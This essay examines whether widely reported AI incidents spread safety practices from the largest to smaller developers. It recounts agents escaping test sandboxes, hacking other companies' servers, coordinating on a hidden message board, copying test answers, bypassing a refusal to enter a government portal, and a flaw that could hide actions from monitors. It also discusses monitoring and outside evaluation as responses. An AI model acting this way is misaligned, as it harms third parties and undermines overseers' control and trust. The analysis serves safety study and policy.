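# How salient incidents spread safety practice from large to small AI developers

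## What it takes for an incident to change another developer

The largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, by revenue, staff and computing power, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Smaller developers, some with only a few dozen staff, train AI models or substantially adapt other companies' models with far less money and far fewer people. A developer of any size can have a salient incident, which is a failure or near-failure so widely reported that other firms have to form an opinion about it. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when a model under test broke out of its sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep it off real networks) and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

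There are two competing views of how such an incident affects the rest of the industry. One is that it spreads safety practices to smaller developers that had lacked them. A safety practice is a repeatable activity meant to prevent harm, such as pre-release testing, monitoring, incident reporting or outside audit. The other is that the companies already doing the most do even more, while the others carry on as before. If that is the usual outcome, each incident widens the gap between large developers and the rest, and the next accident is more likely to come from a firm that didn't learn from the last one.

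Organisational researchers call it vicarious learning when an organisation changes its conduct because of another's experience. Someone at the second firm has to notice the incident and judge it relevant. The firm then needs a remedy to copy, the money for it and the people to carry it out, and it has to keep the practice going once attention fades. If each firm had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of completing each of these six steps, and the chances were independent, about a quarter of firms would complete all six. The chances are probably not independent, since a firm short of money and staff will tend to fail at several steps.

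### From the news to a working practice

Other developers will probably notice an incident that gets wide coverage, but coverage is erratic. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay by Digital Spirits, lists earlier events that could have had the same effect as the Hugging Face break-in but did not. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but hardly anyone was discussing it by the new year. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but the press paid little attention. Anthropic disclosed a sandbox escape by its Mythos model deep inside a 244-page technical document.

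The essay's author suspects that the July event had an effect partly because the laboratories stressed that it mattered. That may be right, but the author also grants that OpenAI's model had devised a previously unknown exploit, which made the event more serious than some of those it is compared with. A handful of cases cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer's size affects which incidents it learns about, since a large company can employ people to read 244-page documents, while a firm of twenty mostly hears about incidents that make major news.

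An incident's relevance is hard to judge because the judgement depends on what staff already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define absorptive capacity as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argue that it rests largely on prior related knowledge. Drawing on psychology, they explain that people store new information by linking it to what they already remember. For example, students who knew Pascal learned another programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, someone who has never built a sandbox will learn from an account of an escape only that a sandbox failed, but an engineer who has built one can check their own systems for the same weak point.

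Firms acquire this capacity largely as a by-product of their own research, so companies with large research staffs have an advantage. Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme case, "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never absorb new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge is. Its managers don't notice the signals that would change their minds until catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Hiring consultants is of limited help, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and people acquire it only by working there. One well-read specialist is not enough either, because colleagues need some background to understand the specialist's explanations.

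Cohen and Levinthal were writing about commercial innovation, so applying their argument to safety is an inference. It seems a fair one, but absorptive capacity is specific to a field. A small AI company may have excellent machine-learning researchers and nobody who knows about network security or child protection.

Fear can also impair judgement. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that a threat to an organisation's vital interests makes its members consider less information and moves decisions up the hierarchy, so the organisation falls back on its best-learned response. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper, explains that in their account people unite when they think the threat comes from outside and expect to beat it. When they trace it to a fault of their own, or expect to lose, they become less united, dissent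 appears and control loosens. On that reasoning, a developer that treats a rival's accident as a public-relations problem will do more of what it was already doing, while one that finds the same flaw in its own systems is more open to change.

It is unclear how far to trust this theory. Staw and his colleagues assembled it from older studies and ran no new test. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of later work. They concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and still needed to establish which threats produce rigidity.

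Suppose the firm does decide that the incident concerns it. It rarely invents a remedy; it looks for one to take over. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, described three processes by which organisations in the same field grow alike, and each is a route by which a safety practice could travel:

- **Coercion.** A law, or another organisation on which the firm depends, such as a major customer, demands the practice.
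- **Imitation.** Managers who are unsure what works copy a firm that appears to know.
- **Professional norms.** People with the same training carry the same standards from one employer to the next.

The three processes affect smaller developers to different degrees. Legislators often exempt firms below a threshold of revenue, staff or computing power, or apply the rule to them later, so legal coercion can miss small developers. A customer's demand still applies to them unless the customer grants an exemption. Imitation requires a remedy that fits the firm copying it, and not every remedy does. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot supervise its use, and so gains little from copying the monitoring that a company applies to traffic on its own servers. None of the three processes depends on the practice working, so firms can converge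 on a useless routine as readily as on a good one.

We therefore need to distinguish adopting a practice, which means announcing it or formally taking it up, from implementing it, which means carrying it out so that behaviour changes. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* that organisations which adopt structures to gain legitimacy tend to leave gaps between those structures and the work people do. An AI safety framework is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer can publish one in an afternoon, but running the tests before every release takes staff and computing time, and sometimes means delaying a product.

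### Who can afford it, and for how long

Much of the cost of a safety practice is fixed. A team that tests models for dangerous capabilities costs roughly the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, but the smaller company has less revenue to cover it. It also has less money, staff and time to spare from its current work.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, followed eleven listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995 and studied their decisions to expand factories, which are expensive and hard to reverse. As results fell further below managers' targets, small firms became more cautious, while large firms either did not react or took more risk. Audia and Greve argue that managers with few resources focus on the point at which the firm would fail, while managers with plenty focus on the target they have missed. Small AI developers may be similarly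 reluctant to commit scarce money that they cannot recover. But the study does not show that small firms cut safety spending, since expanding a factory is a risk taken for growth and a testing programme is meant to reduce risk. The small shipbuilder described in the study also had 589 employees, more than many AI companies have.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of size. A practice costs $2M a year and reliably prevents a kind of accident that would cost a large firm $1bn and a small firm $50M. Each firm multiplies its possible loss by its estimate of the accident's yearly probability and pays for the practice if the result exceeds $2M.

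| Moment | Perceived yearly probability | Large firm's expected loss | Small firm's expected loss | Who pays for the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | 0.5% | $5M | $0.25M | Large firm only |
| Just after it | 5% | $50M | $2.5M | Both |
| When fear has faded | 2% | $20M | $1M | Large firm only |

The large firm pays the $2M a year at any probability above 0.2%, and the small firm pays only above 4%. The incident therefore persuades the small firm to pay, but only while fear keeps its estimate above 4%. The small firm stops paying even though it still thinks the danger is four times as likely as it did before the incident.

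If someone releases a free tool that cuts the cost to $0.2M, the small firm's break-even point drops to 0.4%, so it continues the practice even when its estimate of the risk returns to 0.5%. The practice can also last without a free tool if most of the cost comes at the start. A firm that pays $2M in the first year and $0.2M in each later year will begin while it is frightened and have no reason to stop afterwards. Incidents are therefore likely to leave behind equipment, software and written procedures more often than salaried teams. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about lockout, a small firm that dismisses its testers will also find that starting again after the next incident costs more.

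### When other people bear the loss

The $50M in the example is what the small firm stands to lose, which may be far less than the harm it could do. Suppose its accident would also cause $1bn of damage. Under limited liability, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if the firm is worth $50M, other people bear the remaining $950M. Counting everyone's losses, the practice is worth its cost if the probability of an accident is above 0.2%, but the firm will not pay for it until the probability reaches 4%. Learning more about the danger does not close that gap, because the firm may understand the danger perfectly and still come out ahead by ignoring it. The firm's calculation changes only if the practice becomes cheaper or someone outside the firm demands it.

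Losses also spread between firms through shared reputation. One company's accident lowers trust in every company in its industry, so each has a stake in how the others behave. But they all benefit from the industry's good reputation whether or not they help maintain it, so each is tempted to free ride, relying on the others' safety efforts without contributing. The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a group often fail to supply a good they all want, and when they do supply it, the member with the largest stake tends to contribute a disproportionate share and the small ones contribute little. The second of the rival answers applies this to AI. Small developers may leave safety work to large ones even when no one is ignorant or careless.

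Yet the large firm's stake can help the small firm. If an accident at the small firm would cost the large one $200M in lost business (again an invented figure), and the large firm perceives a 2% chance of one each year, its expected loss is $4M a year. It would gain by paying the small firm's entire $2M bill. It could do the same more cheaply by giving away a testing tool. But several large companies would benefit, and each would rather one of the others paid.

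### Why a small firm might move first

Small developers may be able to change faster than the reasoning so far suggests. A founder with fifteen employees and one product can change the company's testing within a week. Large organisations communicate slowly, require several layers of approval and have procedures that limit what any one manager can change. Sociologists call this structural inertia, and Audia and Greve found signs of it among the shipbuilders they studied. Apart from the effect of poor results, the larger firms were more inert.

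Small firms' disadvantage in knowledge may also shrink when the remedy is simple. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters most where outside knowledge is complex or poorly suited to its needs, and makes no difference in the limiting case where using that knowledge takes no special expertise. A safer default setting in widely used software should therefore reach small firms about as easily as large ones, while a programme for detecting deceptive behaviour in models should not. Fast adoption may not last, though, because a founder who adopts a practice in a week can drop it just as quickly.

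### The dispute over warning shots

People who work on AI policy have debated a version of this question in terms of "warning shots", events serious enough to reveal a larger danger without being the catastrophe itself. The newsletter The Option Space sets out the hopeful view that extreme risks from AI seem too abstract to act on until something concrete happens, and that visible harm would supply the urgency. The main precedent for this view is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, after which governments agreed two binding conventions within five months.

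The Option Space then compared that case with historical ones and found reasons for doubt. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later, but by then a United Nations body had done preparatory work and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. From such cases the newsletter draws five conditions that favour agreement: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions. These conditions are a hypothesis still to be tested, because the newsletter derived them from the same few well-known cases. They also concern treaties between states, though the need for available solutions applies readily to companies too.

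In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a smaller disaster normally causes confusion. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals report the deaths separately, one blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people have moved on by the time investigators find the cause. She thinks an event works as a warning only if it supplies evidence that people already know would confirm the danger, they recognise that evidence quickly, and the event points to a next action. Almost all of that work has to be done beforehand. Her own example is the release of ChatGPT, which led her to leave her field and start campaigning because she had decided long before what a talking computer would mean.

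A comment on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern making a similar point, that seeing an event as a warning shot is a conclusion, and that a near miss supports the opposite conclusion equally well because nothing terrible happened. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, thought political science gave more support to the idea that opportunities for change can open suddenly. He cited the burst of policy-making after ChatGPT, but acknowledged that little of it lasted and that using such opportunities requires preparation.

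Elmore's evidence is a thought experiment and her own experience, and her conclusion favours the kind of campaigning her organisation does. Still, her argument has the same structure as that of Cohen and Levinthal, who studied industrial research and had no stake in the matter. Both argue that the effect new information can have depends on prior knowledge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much preparation a sufficiently alarming event can replace. For smaller developers, the question is whether, when the incident happened, they already had someone on staff who understood it and an affordable remedy available.

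### What would count as evidence

The number of firms that have a safety practice after an incident is weak evidence that the incident led them to adopt it. Some had it already, and others were about to adopt it because a customer had asked or the price had fallen. Measuring the incident's effect therefore requires data from before it, ideally going back far enough to show the existing trend. The figures must also be separated by developer size, because an industry total can rise steeply when four large companies double their safety staff, even if four hundred small ones do nothing.

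Published policies are easy to count, but they only show that a firm has adopted a practice. Measuring implementation requires other evidence, such as test results, inspection findings, staffing, delayed releases and, if accidents are common enough, accident rates. A fair comparison also has to track firms that closed or were sold. Small firms disappear more often than large ones, and if the careless ones fail first, a survey of the survivors will make small firms look more careful than they were as a group.

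Finally, it takes years to find out whether a change lasts. In the worked example, a researcher who visited the small firm just after the incident would have reported a success, but one who visited after the fear had faded would have found the practice gone. The Hugging Face incident is less than three months old, while companies in aviation, meat processing, chemicals and nuclear power have had decades to keep or drop their promises.

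## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the largest developers

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. To measure how well these agents could attack software, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on customers' models, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but did not affect the data of OpenAI's own customers.

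The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported hundreds of agents, and Sabin (2026), in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, reported more than 70,000 messages.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It could have acted much earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board.

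OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran this software on many training runs but not on the test that went wrong, even though it has some of the largest resources in the industry. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company was assessing its own software and had already used the incident to improve it.

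### One testing company, several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). This vicarious learning took nine days and required stored records of every run and the means to search them.

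On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Irregular, a start-up that does security testing for AI developers, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Its spokesperson said that Meta's episode involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One supplier's faulty test environment therefore affected at least two of the largest developers. The Associated Press also names Irregular as the tester in Google's case, but does not trace the hacks there to the same fault. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face incident, which began inside OpenAI's own systems.

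A shared supplier can also spread a remedy. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes a list of practices that it has asked every outside organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should:

- check before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed
- confirm that the task has a solution
- tell the model in plain instructions what it must not touch
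- run a monitor that can end the test

Anthropic's request is coercion in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, applied by a customer without any law. The request covers only Anthropic's own models, but a tester that changes its routine for Anthropic will probably use the new routine for other clients, including small ones.

Some of these practices take few resources. Checking for impossible tasks, for example, takes expertise but far less computing power than monitoring every run. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

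### What the companies stopped, and what it cost

Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI set out its first measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These measures partly concerned Astra, a model it was then preparing for release.

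| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by run | Many Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
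| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not published | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for a second time | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Announced on 28 September |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) is the source for the date the largest run restarted. OpenAI described great cost and delay but gave no dollar figure. The only resource estimate it gave was for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

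That cost grows with use, so a small developer would pay less in total than OpenAI. The staffing is harder to scale down. When the system raises its most serious alert, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A company of fifteen people would struggle to keep someone qualified on call day and night.

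Every stoppage in the table was at OpenAI or Anthropic. The Associated Press timeline records disclosures by Meta and Google but no pause at either, so the response was uneven even among the four largest developers.

### What the incident caused

Some of the effort that companies described after July had begun earlier. The clearest example is Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which both Fortune (2026) and Anthropic date to April. The company had decided that its new Mythos model would attract well-equipped attackers and that its defences were falling behind. Anthropic says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists the transfer beside the summer's pauses, so a reader could easily mistake it for a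 response to the break-ins.

OpenAI attributes its August slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. The halt to research runs came immediately after the incident, so the incident probably caused it. The additional monitoring of Astra followed a decision on 7 August about that model's abilities, and OpenAI might well have imposed it even without the incident. There is no way to tell how much each reason contributed to the two-week RL pause.

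OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August measures had therefore left at least one route to the internet open.

OpenAI is the only source for the length of its pauses and the cost of its monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, checked other parts of its account during six days at the company. Sabin reported that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the hack. They did not think it had deceived them, but could not confirm this.

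In October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic's account of its own conduct is also mostly unverified. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and this admission deserves more trust because it is unflattering. The company has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

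### Outsiders inside the companies

The largest developers also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Testing that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

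Before the incident, METR had studied what models could get away with inside the four largest developers and had placed a tester at Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. The study appeared in May. The summer's events probably helped turn an occasional arrangement into a public commitment, first by Anthropic and then, on 12 September, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

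In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. METR is the only organisation with this level of access. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, works under narrower terms and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

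OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.

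The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. For example, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

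Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, raised similar objections in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

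Judging by the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer to its promise than OpenAI has. But six people can read only part of what a large developer produces, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process developed over decades.

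### What remained by December

Nearly all the stoppages had ended by 1 October. A pause is supposed to end once the company has fixed the problem, so this alone does not show that the companies lost interest. After the September incident, OpenAI told Mills that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added safeguards. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that the agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses before restarting. Finding real faults makes such a test more convincing, but OpenAI both set the condition for restarting and decided that it had met it.

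OpenAI kept some of its promises in full. It said on 21 July that it would publish a technical report within weeks (OpenAI, 2026), and did so on 26 August. The report met one demand from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who wanted the details released for others to study. He had also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

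Developers continued to release products. OpenAI began supplying Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Mills reported from Anthropic's documentation that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in tests it could pass only by escaping. Mowshowitz also mentions new releases by Google and Meta, Argon and Wonder. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, due to that model's behaviour in tests, is therefore the main case in which a developer gave up a planned product.

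David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in late 2026 and argued that the deeper problem was culture. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that in three and a half years, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If absorptive capacity depends on what staff already know, a company without such people will learn less from accidents, both its own and other companies'.

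Staff who resign in protest are not a representative sample, but Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism. He added that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from their use, arguing that this was how anyone would discover that further scaling was too dangerous. Mowshowitz thought Robinson's remedy was necessary but too weak for future systems. He also reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in the same week.

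California's attorney general criticized OpenAI's culture more harshly when he sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he accused it of putting growth ahead of safety and counted the Hugging Face incident among 80 that he said showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

### Whether effort follows warning signs

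Some people who work on AI safety think a company puts in only as much safety effort as visible incidents make worthwhile. An incident alarms managers, customers and governments, so the company spends more on safety. The spending prevents further incidents, the alarm fades, and spending gradually falls until another incident occurs. On this view, OpenAI's models had become more capable while its precautions lagged, and the break-in forced it to catch up.

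A simple model with invented numbers shows what this would imply. Suppose that a company's yearly units of safety spending equal its number of visible incidents, and that the number of incidents equals 100 divided by the units of safety work anyone does on its models. The two balance at 10 units of spending and 10 incidents. If a charity then adds 5 units of similar work for free, incidents fall, the company spends less, and the new balance is about 7.8 units and 7.8 incidents. Total safety work rises by only 2.8 units because the company cuts its own by 2.2.

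Suppose there is no charity and the models are twice as dangerous, so that 200 replaces 100. The company raises its spending to about 14 units, but incidents also rise to about 14. A company that only reacts will do more safety work every year and still have more accidents.

The model includes no motive besides fear of visible trouble, but Anthropic's conduct before July suggests that there are others. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. No public scandal forced either step. A defender of the argument could answer that these were also warning signs, which the company happened to see first. That is fair, but it implies that a developer with good internal monitoring can respond before an accident reaches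 the public.

Another reply is that the signs may not fade. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators who went to OpenAI, told Sabin that hardening sandboxes alone was a losing battle, because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. If she is right, accidents will keep reminding companies of the danger. Relying on these reminders is a poor substitute for foresight, since it works only while each accident is small enough to recover from. Some people at OpenAI instead told Mills that the Hugging Face incident was a one-off and that later disclosures would probably be less severe. One would expect to hear such views before effort declines.

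The months since July cannot show whether these safety measures will last once the alarm fades, because it has not yet faded. New disclosures about the largest developers came in August, September and October, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A quiet period would be a better test, because OpenAI would have to decide whether to invite its assessors back after their six weeks or four months, and whether to keep using a fifth more computing power for monitoring when the monitors had found nothing for some time.

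## What smaller developers did after July 2026

Most smaller AI developers were far behind the largest on safety before the Hugging Face incident, and some were falling further back. The best guide to where they stood is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published this edition in July but stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than five weeks before the break-in.

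Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release and whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

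| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI (US) | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 | No |
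| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

In July the top three companies averaged 2.32, and the five others that the institute had also graded in December averaged 0.84. The gap was 1.48 points, up from about 1.28 in December. It grew because companies near the bottom did worse. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all dropped, while none of the top three improved its letter grade. Meta, which has far more money and staff than most of the companies below it, was the only one of the five to rise. The other four averaged 0.72.

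The two editions are not strictly comparable because the institute added two indicators, on how a company responds to serious incidents and on military use of its models, and a new expert joined the panel. Both indicators belong to the current-harms area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If they reduced the five lower companies' grades in that area by a full letter and did not affect the top three, the gap would grow by about 0.17 points, most of the 0.20 increase. That assumption is extreme, but an increase this small could easily come from the change in method.

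The new incident indicator could distort the next comparison too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models since the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the experts may give them lower scores. The gap between them and smaller developers would then shrink even if no smaller developer had changed its practices.

A low score can also mean that a company disclosed little. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure and cannot verify what companies claim. The five companies that answered its survey hold the top five places. Answering is one of the indicators, and it also gives the experts more to credit. xAI answered earlier surveys but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Missing information may explain part of that fall. But Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer either, finished only 0.01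 points behind Z.ai.

In mid-2026, the leading developers were also loosening the practices that smaller ones might copy. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Imitation, in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, can spread these weaker promises to smaller developers as easily as it spreads stronger ones.

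### Moonshot and a sandbox someone else set up

The Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in. It planned to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) by 27 July, six days after OpenAI explained its part in the incident. Anyone could download them by 7 August, so any delay the incident caused was less than two weeks.

Moonshot had a weaker reason to wait than OpenAI did. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined K3 before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. But a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it has only one chance to find a problem before release.

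In early August an American start-up, Frontier Security, announced that K3 had escaped from a sandbox. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier was testing K3 on defensive security tasks when the model examined its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. K3 copied the test's official files from GitHub and searched them for the answers. It did not break into anyone's systems. The sandbox blocked incoming connections but let the model send requests out, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

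Frontier built the sandbox with Inspect, free software that the British institute publishes for testing models, but some early coverage, including The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, described the sandbox as the institute's own. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the software themselves. It seems to be right about the configuration, because Frontier ran the test and unintentionally left a route to the internet open.

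Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, admitted that the sandbox leaked but argued that K3 exploited the leak because it lacked internal guardrails. His evidence that K3 differs from American models is weak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also used gaps in their test environments, although Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out that those models were unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards. A fair comparison would test a released American model in the same sandbox, with the leak still open. According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, Frontier's own researchers warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut.

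These articles all rely on Frontier's account of the test, apart from the institute's objection. Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters or Bloomberg. We can infer little about its conduct from this, since a company can decline to comment and still change its tests later.

Moonshot also had less evidence to work with than Anthropic had in July, because Frontier held the test records. Its main options were to train its next model not to look for answers in this way and to test for the behavior before publishing the weights.

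### Mistral's charge of negligence

In a television interview on 29 September, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused competitors of using the American debate about caution to hide their own negligence. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that he named no company but evidently meant OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been calling for slower development.

Mensch acknowledged the danger, explaining that an agent with many tools and the freedom to act alone becomes hard to predict. But he objected to slowing the whole industry as a universal solution. He wanted companies to watch what their agents do, limit the tools they can use, block abnormal actions and build systems that contain them.

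OpenAI's missed warning in May and its failure to monitor the July test support the charge of negligence. TecnoAndroid also reports that in June an OpenAI agent collecting health statistics got around a refusal and entered an Australian government portal without permission. The portal's data was aggregated, and there was no sign that personal information had leaked. Better monitoring and containment might have prevented all of these incidents, as Mensch's argument implies.

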